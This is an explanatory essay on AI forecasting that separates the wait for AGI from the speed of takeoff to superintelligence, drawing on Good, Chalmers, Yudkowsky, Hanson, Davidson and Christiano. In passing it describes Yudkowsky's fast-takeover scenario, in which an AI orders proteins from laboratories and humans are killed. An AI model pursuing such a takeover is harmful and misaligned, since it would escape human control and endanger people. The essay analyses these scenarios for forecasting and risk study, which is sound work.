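# Time until AGI and speed of progress after it: reasoning about the two timescales separately

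## The two intervals: time until AGI, and time from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence involve two intervals. The first runs from now until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. The second runs from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The two are easy to confuse because people don't distinguish them in everyday talk about how fast AI is moving.

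A long wait for AGI would not necessarily mean slow progress after it, even though hard problems do not usually become easy overnight. Researchers have tried to build thinking machines since the 1950s. Even if AGI took another thirty years, that history would show how quickly humans do AI research, and once AGI exists, humans need no longer be the ones doing it. Decades of waiting might then be followed by a transition to superintelligence that takes months. How seriously to take that possibility depends on how the two intervals are related, and they could be related in several ways.

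The time to AGI is the interval from now until AGI, and forecasts of it are usually called timelines. The takeoff time is the interval from AGI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs because AI systems improve AI systems. It is one mechanism that could make takeoff short, but a sudden large increase in the supply of computer chips might do the same with little self-improvement.

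All of these terms have competing definitions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. The difference hardly matters in conversation, but it matters a good deal when someone estimates timelines in years.

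### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosion takes up one paragraph of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
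2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those better machines are themselves ultraintelligent, so steps 2 and 3 apply to them too, and to whatever they design.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers filled it in by arguing that if humans design a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any humans could have made. Since humans made the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning then applies to the second machine.

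The five steps include no dates. They form a conditional, and its strength is the same whether the first ultraintelligent machine arrives in 1980 or 2180. Good separately thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a sentence reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth. That forecast failed, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because no step relies on it.

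Good's steps don't specify a duration either. A chain of machines in which each took forty years to design the next would satisfy every step, even though the word "explosion" suggests speed. So would a chain in which each improvement was half the size of the one before, which would never get very far above its starting point. The steps lead to a fast takeoff only if each round of redesign is short and the gains do not shrink too quickly. In 1951, Turing had given a rough duration, though also no starting date. He expected that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

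Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the timescales explicit variables in the argument for superintelligence. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, but remarked that the precise values are not too important. They can also vary independently. The argument remains valid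 if the first interval is five hundred years and each of the others is two.

### Three ideas under one name

For a long time, people discussed both intervals under the single heading of "the singularity", which hid which arguments depended on a date. In a short 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

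The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Its strong form holds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponentials, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology will arrive, including AI. The event-horizon school of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong form holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind's choices would require being that smart. The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good. It holds that if technology can improve on the intelligence that produces technology, the result is a feedback loop. Its strong form holds that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and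 that the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Of the three schools, only accelerating change needs a trend that is already running before AGI. It gets its dates by extrapolating that trend, so if the trend changes or never existed, the school has no basis for them. The other two start from an event, the creation of a smarter-than-human mind, and make claims about what follows it. Someone can hold either view whether they expect the event next year or in three centuries. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) contrasts two uses of the word: John von Neumann apparently used it for ordinary progress getting ever faster, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence".

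The two intervals are also hardest to separate in the accelerating change school, because it uses one curve to predict both the date of AGI and the pace of progress afterward. If the curve is slow now, the school expects slow progress after AGI too. Yudkowsky objected that predicting the state of the world in 2099 by extending today's version of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong explosion thesis, which holds that progress after that arrival runs on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons.

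A pre-AGI trend can still carry information about takeoff even if it is useless for dating AGI. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time, and AI researchers take over the work at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. In general, if a doubling takes T years at human speed, the whole series takes T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T, or four years when T is two. Physical limits would end the series before speed became infinite. The calculation doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive, but the four-year total comes directly from the hardware trend. If chips had improved at a fifth of the pace, the same reasoning would give twenty years.

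### Sure of the explosion, unsure of the date

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky also used hardware trends to estimate a date, and expected a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete. By the time he wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he was highly confident that an intelligence explosion would happen but thought nobody could say when, a combination many people find odd at first.

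Yudkowsky explains his agnosticism in the paper's fifth section. Everyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wrote, would love to know how much time remained, but "we don't see how we could reasonably obtain strong information about this question". He gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1988 that a computer would need about a hundred teraflops (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second) to equal the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's schedule, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argued that even if hardware were what mattered most, the amount required is far less certain than Moore's law, so the arrival date would still be unpredictable. He thought this uncertainty still had to be expressed as some spread of probability over the decades, and he reported that his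 own median and that of his colleague Carl Shulman were forty-five years apart.

Yudkowsky's confidence in an intelligence explosion has a different basis. He asked what return, in added intelligence, a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He sketched three outcomes, borrowing the multiplication factor that physicists had used for the first nuclear reactor. If returns fall off steeply, so that an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If returns are just enough to keep growth going, as in the world economy, the result is an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. If returns are well above that level, the result is an explosion. He believed that the historical record, especially human evolution, rules out most of the regular growth curves that would not end in an explosion.

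Someone can consistently be unsure when AGI will arrive and confident that progress after it would be fast. The arrival date depends on many uncertain things, while researchers can at least try to test the shape of a growth curve against the past. Similarly, someone who knows that a forest is dry may be sure that a fire would spread but have no idea when one will start.

Yudkowsky was much more confident that superintelligence would follow AGI than about how fast it would. He made "no pretense" of being able to state a rate, and he listed the slope of the self-improvement curve near human level among the questions on which new information would be valuable. He also left open the possibility that human-level AI might itself be the product of earlier self-improvement that had already used up the easy gains. The two intervals would then be hard to separate, because the process that shortened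 the time until AGI would also have slowed progress after it.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Writers measure takeoff time between different start and end points. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

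Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), moves the starting point back to before AGI. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year. Davidson concedes in the full report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, that 20% is a fairly arbitrary choice. A few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already be changing beyond recognition. He starts before AGI because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period leading up to it, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge effect.

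Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output rather than AI milestones. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Because the test concerns the order of these events, it gives a yes or no answer rather than a number of years.

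| Start and end points | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days |
| AGI to superintelligence | Davidson | Probably under 1 year |
| AI could automate 20%, then 100%, of cognitive tasks in the economy | Davidson | Median about 3 years |
| The same, for tasks in software and hardware research | Open Philanthropy | Median about 5 years |
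| Companies in fact use AI for 20%, then over 95%, of economic tasks | Davidson | About 10 years, if the AI is aligned |
| A 4-year doubling of world output before a 1-year doubling | Christiano, in AI Impacts | Slow if yes, fast if no |

Four of these rows come from one person's picture of the future, yet they range from under a year to ten years. A reader who learns only that Davidson expects takeoff to last "about three years" therefore knows little about his forecast. Labels such as "slow" and "moderate" add to the confusion, because a five-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's standard and could easily be slow by Christiano's. Two people may agree on every event and still disagree about which label applies.

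Davidson's starting point also means that takeoff happens before AGI. A takeoff that ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks ends at roughly the moment of AGI, so it is the last part of the time until AGI. Asking how the two intervals are related then means asking how a part relates to its whole. When someone reports that takeoff speed and timelines are correlated, it helps to check first which takeoff they mean.

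Differences in how people define AGI can also create an apparent correlation between the two intervals. Ajeya Cotra writes in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that the people with the shortest timelines disproportionately have a milder kind of "AGI" in mind, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will be. Suppose a system that some people call AGI appears in 2028, one that does all cognitive work appears in 2034, and superintelligence appears in 2035. Takeoff lasts seven years if the first system counts as AGI, but one year if only the second does. If forecasters all expected this sequence but defined AGI differently, those with shorter timelines would also predict slower takeoffs.

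### Speed, smoothness and effects

Continuous progress has no sudden jumps, but it can be arbitrarily fast, even though "continuous" is often paired with "slow". Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but dangerously steep to ski down. Even with no discontinuity, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year and about 60% to one of less than five. He gave only about 6% to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Discontinuous progress can also be slow overall, since AI could leap forward once and then take another twenty years to reach superintelligence.

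The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI began to describe AGI as a continuous process of incremental improvement. This is a view about how smooth progress will be, and a company can hold it while expecting the process to be over in two years.

AI's economic effects can also lag behind its capabilities. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, and deployment to take around ten. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth figures, workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people may be reluctant to hand over decisions even when there is evidence that it is safe. If AI is not aligned with human wishes, he expected the opposite order, since such systems might act on their own and ignore these obstacles. Sarma and colleagues report survey medians of 2047 for machines that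 outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a much larger gap of the same kind.

World output is therefore an unreliable measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part starts small and grows much faster than the rest. Total output changes little until that part is about to dominate it, then rises sharply. So a takeoff can fail Christiano's test for slowness even if the technology advanced slowly. In an exchange about Christiano's definition, Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that he expected growth of 3,000% a year. In his main scenario, growth stayed near 5% until everyone was dead, so the takeoff would never appear in the output statistics.

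Cotra proposes physical technology as a better yardstick. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI improves itself for some months while little else changes, and centuries' worth of technology follows within months, weeks or even days. On the view called slow in this debate, though it too would count as very fast elsewhere, self-improvement has to wait for robots and factories, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

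### Three senses of "separable"

The two intervals are logically separable if every combination of values is consistent. Good's and Chalmers's arguments establish this, or come close to it. For example, someone can say without contradiction that AGI is two hundred years away and that superintelligence will follow within a week. But logical separability is a weak property, because logically separable quantities can still be correlated, as a person's height and shoe size are.

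The two intervals are causally separable if neither affects the other, so that AGI arriving earlier or later would not change how long takeoff lasts. If a disaster halted all work, including chip production, for five years and work then resumed where it stopped, AGI would arrive five years late and takeoff would last as long as it would have anyway. If a five-year ban stopped large training runs but chip factories kept working, unused computing power would accumulate. This stock, usually called an overhang, would be available to any new software when the ban ended and could make takeoff faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* that shorter timelines are more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there is less of a compute overhang.

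Finally, the intervals are statistically separable if learning the length of one does not change one's estimate of the other. They can fail this test even if neither affects the other, because both may depend on a third factor, most obviously how hard intelligence is to build. Suppose, as an invented example, that intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within twenty years, and takeoff, whenever it comes, has an 80% chance of being fast. If it is hard, those chances are 20% and 30%. The initial probability of a fast takeoff is therefore 55%. If twenty years pass without AGI, the chance that intelligence is easy to build drops from 50% to 20%, and the probability of a fast takeoff drops to 40%. The estimate falls because the wait is evidence that intelligence is hard to build, not because the wait affects the takeoff. The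 disaster that only delayed AGI by five years would have left the estimate at 55%, provided that everybody knew why AGI was late.

In Davidson's estimates, easier AGI means both a shorter wait and a faster takeoff. His median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. With that assumption, he gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff of under a year. With a median of 10^31, which would bring AGI much closer, the chance rose to about 40%. But if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, shorter timelines go with slower takeoffs, because AI that can speed up research appears earlier and brings AGI forward. In Davidson's model, cutting two years from takeoff, which he measures from 20% to 100% of tasks, delayed full automation by three years.

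So logical separability implies neither causal nor statistical separability. All combinations of the two intervals are consistent in the invented example, yet twenty years without AGI still move the estimate by fifteen points. All combinations are also consistent in the case of the training ban, where the delay does change the takeoff. Nor do causal and statistical separability imply each other. Altman's overhang makes takeoff faster after a longer wait, whereas Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that if full automation of AI research comes only in 2045, takeoff will probably be slower than it would have been after an early arrival. Both may be right, because delay could speed up takeoff in any given world while late arrival is a sign of a world in which takeoff is slow. If the two effects happened to be equally strong, they would cancel, and a forecaster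 would see no correlation between the intervals even though they were causally connected.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* applies the same distinction to policy. It concludes that takeoff can be softer when timelines happen to be short, but that shortening timelines by investing more would probably make takeoff faster.

### The four combinations

In a footnote, Altman arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two matrix, with AGI soon or far off and takeoff slow or fast. All four combinations are consistent, though some have more supporters than others.

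*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, combines a short time until AGI with fast progress from AGI to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI systems advance from a superhuman coder to superintelligence during 2027, in a series of steps within months of each other. *AI 2027* acknowledges large uncertainty but treats superintelligence before 2028 as plausible.

Altman called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant, which is a preference rather than a forecast. In the same document, he expected even a transition that starts slowly to go quickly in its final stages. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the fullest case for this position, partly by arguing that a handful of similar companies can coordinate more easily now than a larger and more varied group could later. Its two authors say that neither of them fully accepts it. Cotra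 suspects that expecting this combination is now common among people who are not much worried about catastrophe from AI, many of whom think AGI is a few years away and that its effects on the physical world will take a very long time to appear.

In 2010, Chalmers predicted a long wait for AGI followed by a fast takeoff. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the steps beyond it. He thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Davidson's report follows the same pattern less starkly, with a median date of 2043 for AGI and less than a year from there to superintelligence.

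Forethought expects a long wait followed by a slow takeoff only if AI research resists automation until 2045. Few people in this literature predict that combination outright, perhaps because those who believe it see little urgency in writing about it. The matrix also has no cell for a view that Cotra attributes to most sceptics: AI will automate scientific research, research will go modestly faster or just avoid slowing down, and there will be no takeoff.

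## The argument that slow research says little about the speed of the explosion

AI research has long had a reputation for slow progress, and some people take this as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could be fast. Yudkowsky replied to them in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He thought they were confusing the speed of research on a thing with the speed of the thing itself. Laid out in premises, the argument is this:

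1. Before AGI, the pace of progress depends on how fast humans find ideas.
2. After AGI, it depends on how fast machines improve machines.
3. Before AGI, machines contribute nothing to their own improvement, or too little for the process to keep itself going.
4. So the pace before AGI is poor evidence about the pace after it.

The argument needs premise 3 because without it, the historical record would already include some of the later process. If machines had been improving machines since the 1950s and progress had still been slow, that would be a good reason to expect a slow takeoff.

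The conclusion removes one reason to expect a slow takeoff, but it doesn't support expecting a fast one. Someone could accept all four lines of the argument and still expect takeoff to last decades because, for example, chip factories take years to build.

### Chicago Pile-1

Yudkowsky's main illustration is the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". That same year Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus trigger reactions in others, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938. On 2 December 1942, just over nine years after Szilard's idea, Enrico Fermi's team started a self-sustaining reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago.

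The behaviour of such a pile depends on its multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. A round of N fissions leads to *k*N fissions in the next round and *k*ⁿN after *n* rounds. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, so each round was only 0.06% larger than the one before, and the intensity took roughly 1,200 rounds to double.

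How long 1,200 rounds last depends on how soon the neutrons appear. According to Yudkowsky's chapter, a hundred fissions of uranium-235 release 242 neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Another 1.58 neutrons follow about ten seconds later on average, as the products of fission decay. These delayed neutrons are only 0.65% of the total, but they account for nearly all of the average delay:

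(242 × 0.0001 + 1.58 × 10) / 243.58 ≈ 0.065 seconds

Yudkowsky rounds this up to a tenth of a second, so 1,200 rounds take two minutes. The calculation is rough, since the unrounded figure would give a little over one minute, but two minutes is the doubling time that Fermi's team observed. They let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this is fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

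If prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the 1,200 rounds would have taken about a tenth of a second, and the same 16,000-fold increase less than two seconds. That would have required an overall *k* of only about 1.007. So a change of well under one percent in *k* would have made the reaction a thousand times faster, with the same physicists and the same nine years of research.

We can't infer anything about the doubling time from those nine years. If someone had discovered fission in 1934 and Fermi had built an identical pile four years earlier, its intensity would still have doubled every two minutes. This is a counterexample to the rule that whatever takes a long time to invent will work slowly.

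Yudkowsky did not claim that it shows much more than that. In the chapter he called the case "loosely analogous". In a blog exchange with Robin Hanson that includes *Friendliness Factors* (Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008), he called the analogy "inexact". He reasoned that physicists can calculate a steady rate of growth because one fission is much like another, but a programmer, human or not, cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so every round of self-improvement needs a new idea.

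### Where the comparison breaks down

Another difference, more important for the argument, is that the research and the reaction in Chicago were separate activities. The difficulty of nuclear physics had no effect on how long a neutron took to appear. But an intelligence explosion consists largely of AI research, done by machines instead of people. If the field has been slow because good ideas about intelligence are rare, the machines will have to look for the same ideas.

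Premises 1 to 3 therefore don't quite establish the conclusion. They show that AGI changes who does the research, but leave open whether the problem stays equally hard. As a rough model, progress per year equals research effort per year times the progress each unit of effort yields. AGI could raise the effort enormously, but the yield depends on how hard the problem is, and slow past progress is some evidence that the yield is low.

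If getting from AGI to superintelligence would take human researchers a hundred years, and machines do the work a thousand times as fast, takeoff lasts about five weeks. If the problem is ten times harder, takeoff lasts a year. Slow progress before AGI suggests a harder problem, so it should move a forecaster toward the longer estimate. But the speed-up is also uncertain. If it is ten, the hundred years of work take ten years, and if it is a million, they take less than an hour. This uncertainty is much greater than any that the past pace of research could resolve, so that pace is poor evidence about how long takeoff will last.

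We may also have misjudged how fast AI has progressed. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests that people picture intelligence as a scale running from a village idiot to Einstein, and call everything below the idiot dumb. An AI could improve steadily from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and seem equally useless at both. Once it reached the human range, it might cross the small gap from idiot to Einstein in a month. Yudkowsky didn't find this exact scenario plausible, because he didn't expect steady progress. But it shows how decades of apparent stagnation could be partly due to people not noticing progress below the human level.

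### Do humans set the pace before AGI, and machines after it?

Premise 1 is too simple if it means that only ideas matter, because faster chips also bring AGI closer. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that researchers need less understanding to build an AI as hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, with no understanding.

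But humans also design the chips, which is why Yudkowsky objected to extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. In the exchange with Hanson, he said he would not have bet against extending it from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of people would still be doing the work. So premise 1 holds if it means that human thought limited both the ideas and the hardware.

Yudkowsky used physics to support premise 2. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that a brain a million times faster than ours is physically possible. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But this argument is only about what physical law allows, and engineers may need decades to get near that speed or may never do so.

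Research also involves more than thinking. In Yudkowsky's own scenario for a fast takeover, the AI has to order proteins from laboratories, some of which advertise a turnaround of 72 hours. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would do about 8,000 years of thinking before each delivery. It might need very few deliveries, but the laboratories would still partly determine how fast it progressed. Premise 2 should therefore say that machines *and whatever they have to wait for* determine the speed after AGI. Where human researchers face the same delays, the speed of past research is informative about the speed after AGI.

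### Is feedback really too weak before AGI?

For decades, programmers have used computers to build better computers, so machines have contributed to their own improvement. Premise 3 depends on whether those contributions compound.

Yudkowsky thought they mostly didn't. One of his examples was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. It might become 50% faster if it is run on its own code. But the faster compiler produces the same output as before, so a second pass gains nothing.

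His longer example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse as part of a plan to use computers to make people more intelligent. Hanson had suggested that if tools that improve tools could let a small group outpace the world, Engelbart was a good candidate. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools made it easier to move text around but didn't help with the hard part of writing, which happens inside the brain. If Engelbart overestimated the share of intellectual work that tools could touch by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%, and very little of that would go into still better tools. A 50% boost that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1% levels off at a total gain of about 67%.

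Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, when many innovations make it possible to improve things that nobody could usefully change before. I. J. Good's argument concerns machines that design better machines, but a society that invents writing or science also becomes better at inventing.

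Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements. Yudkowsky made up his 20% and 2% to illustrate how a large gain could shrink, and Hanson's question appeals to common sense about offices. The distinction between one-off and compounding gains is still useful, because a worker can become much more productive without becoming any better at improving computers. But premise 3 remains an empirical claim, which could have been true in 2008 and become false later. Any measured acceleration of AI research by AI before AGI is evidence against it.

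### What the physicists knew beforehand

Chicago Pile-1 is also evidence against a stronger version of the argument, which says that we can't learn anything about the speed of progress after AGI from what happens before it. Fermi knew in advance how the pile would behave, and calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, describes earlier experiments on each of the main arrangements of uranium and graphite in the pile. In those experiments, the best arrangement had a multiplication factor of 1.07, before allowing for neutrons that escape through the surface.

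The pile also gave warning as it grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so even a pile that cannot sustain a reaction has some activity. If S stray neutrons appear in each round, the total settles at

S(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = S / (1 − *k*)

This is ten times S at a *k* of 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99, and a thousand times at 0.999. The readings therefore climb steeply before the threshold, and a physicist who plots their reciprocal can see where it will reach zero. Fermi's team left an indium foil near the centre of the growing pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning.

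On the day of the experiment, Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi had it drawn halfway out and pointed to the level where the trace would flatten, and it flattened there. The same happened after each of the next few pulls. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing.

The delayed neutrons were also part of the plan. A declassified Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, explains that they made the early reactors easy to control because the number of neutrons took minutes, or perhaps seconds, to double.

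The physicists had excellent evidence about the speed of the reaction before it happened. It came from measuring the same process while it was still too weak to sustain itself, and from having a theory to interpret the measurements, not from how long their research had taken. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much today's systems contribute to building better ones. But *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* stresses that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, so it would be much harder to say where the threshold lies, or whether there is one.

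In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over how much comfort to take from weaker precursors to powerful AI. Christiano had written that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky replied that claims of this kind are often true, though not in the way the speaker imagines. He said there was an almost critical nuclear pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. People had built nuclear systems before that, but these had hardly any net power output. Likewise, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

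This shows that a precursor can be very close to the real thing in design and time, yet useless for the same purpose. The joke about the hour is a little unfair to the physicists, though, since they had been taking readings for weeks. AI also differs from uranium in a way that favours Christiano's view, because nobody would have paid for the output of a pile at a *k* of 0.99, whereas people pay for AI well short of AGI, and some of them use it to do AI research. The two men disagree about how useful the precursors will be and how long they will last, and the history of one reactor isn't enough to settle that.

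### Hanson's objection

Hanson's more basic complaint was about using nuclear reactions to think about AI at all. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that every comparison uses some features of a thing and ignores others, and that this choice is good or bad only for a given purpose. His example was a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much it bends. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colour. Comparing it with a mask would help us decide about the wall, but not work out how much effort it takes to carry the hammer around.

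Hanson preferred to forecast the arrival of machine intelligence using abstractions from economists who study innovation and growth. Thousands of researchers had tested these abstractions against real cases for decades, while Yudkowsky had mostly developed his own. Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

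Hanson's economic history doesn't lead to a forecast of steady growth, however. He saw a series of growth modes, long periods in which growth kept to a roughly steady rate until a much faster mode replaced it. In the 2008 exchange he listed four:

| Growth mode | Began, years ago | Lasted until the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 600 million | About 598 million years |
| Humans | About 2 million | About 2 million years |
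| Farming | About 10,000 | About 9,800 years |
| Industry | About 200 | Not yet over |

Each faster mode of economic growth appeared with little warning. Farming raised the growth rate about a hundredfold. Hanson estimated from the statistics of these transitions that another was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. He expected the transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

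Even Hanson, Yudkowsky's main critic, thought that a wait of decades could end in growth far faster than anything in history. He expected the most likely trigger, computer emulations of scanned human brains, to take two to six decades. He objected mainly to the idea that one AI would produce such growth alone, within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual revolution, like those of farming and industry, that unfolds over decades or centuries. That description is fair to how he thought inventions accumulate but misleading about his estimates.

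The record of past growth supports the argument by showing that a long slow period is no sign that the next one will be slow. Anyone who had forecast the industrial era's growth from the farming era's would have been badly wrong, and thousands of years of slow growth would only have made them more confident in the forecast.

But Hanson's method also conflicts with the conclusion that the earlier pace is poor evidence. It treats the pace before the transition, multiplied by the right factor, as among the best evidence about the pace after it. He arrived at a doubling time of a week to a month by assuming that the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as earlier ones. At 5% growth a year, the economy doubles in about fourteen years, so doubling every month would be about 170 times faster. If today's economy took twenty-eight years to double, the same jump would give a doubling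 time of two months.

Hanson's forecast of the new doubling time would barely change if the next transition came fifty years later than expected, because growth stays at about the same rate within a mode. His framework therefore supports treating the two intervals separately, though past speed still matters. Past speed is easy to confuse with the length of the wait, because we tend to call research slow both when it makes little progress in a year and when it has a long way to go.

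Four modes are limited evidence that the series will continue. They give only three completed transitions, one of them from animal evolution, and what is growing differs between modes. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

Yudkowsky replied that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI on one list assumes what has to be proved, that self-improving AI will behave like the others. He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We could note that other people who drank it died, or we could work from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second way would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, and he preferred this kind of reasoning when causes change.

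Yudkowsky accepted that this reply has limits. He said that his causal reasoning could support only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that things should speed up at a certain point, and not that a doubling time would be cut in half. He was prepared to be indignant if engineers who thought a million times faster made slower progress than human ones, and that seems fair. But "faster than humans" is a much weaker claim than "superintelligent within a week". Hanson's objection applies to claims about a specific speed, which need either a tested model or a track record. Yudkowsky also withdrew a remark that economists don't study where discoveries come from, after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on the subject. The argument for separating research speed from explosion speed still holds, but it can't be used to estimate the speed of the explosion.

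### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's argument sets separate time limits for reaching AI and for the later steps to AI+ and AI++, and it does not rely on nuclear physics. He also defended each step on different grounds, so the separation does not rest only on the choice of deadlines.

He pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence by a blind process, which suggests that engineers can produce it too, and added that they might otherwise copy a brain in enough detail. These are reasons to expect AI to arrive, but they aren't evidence about what happens afterward.

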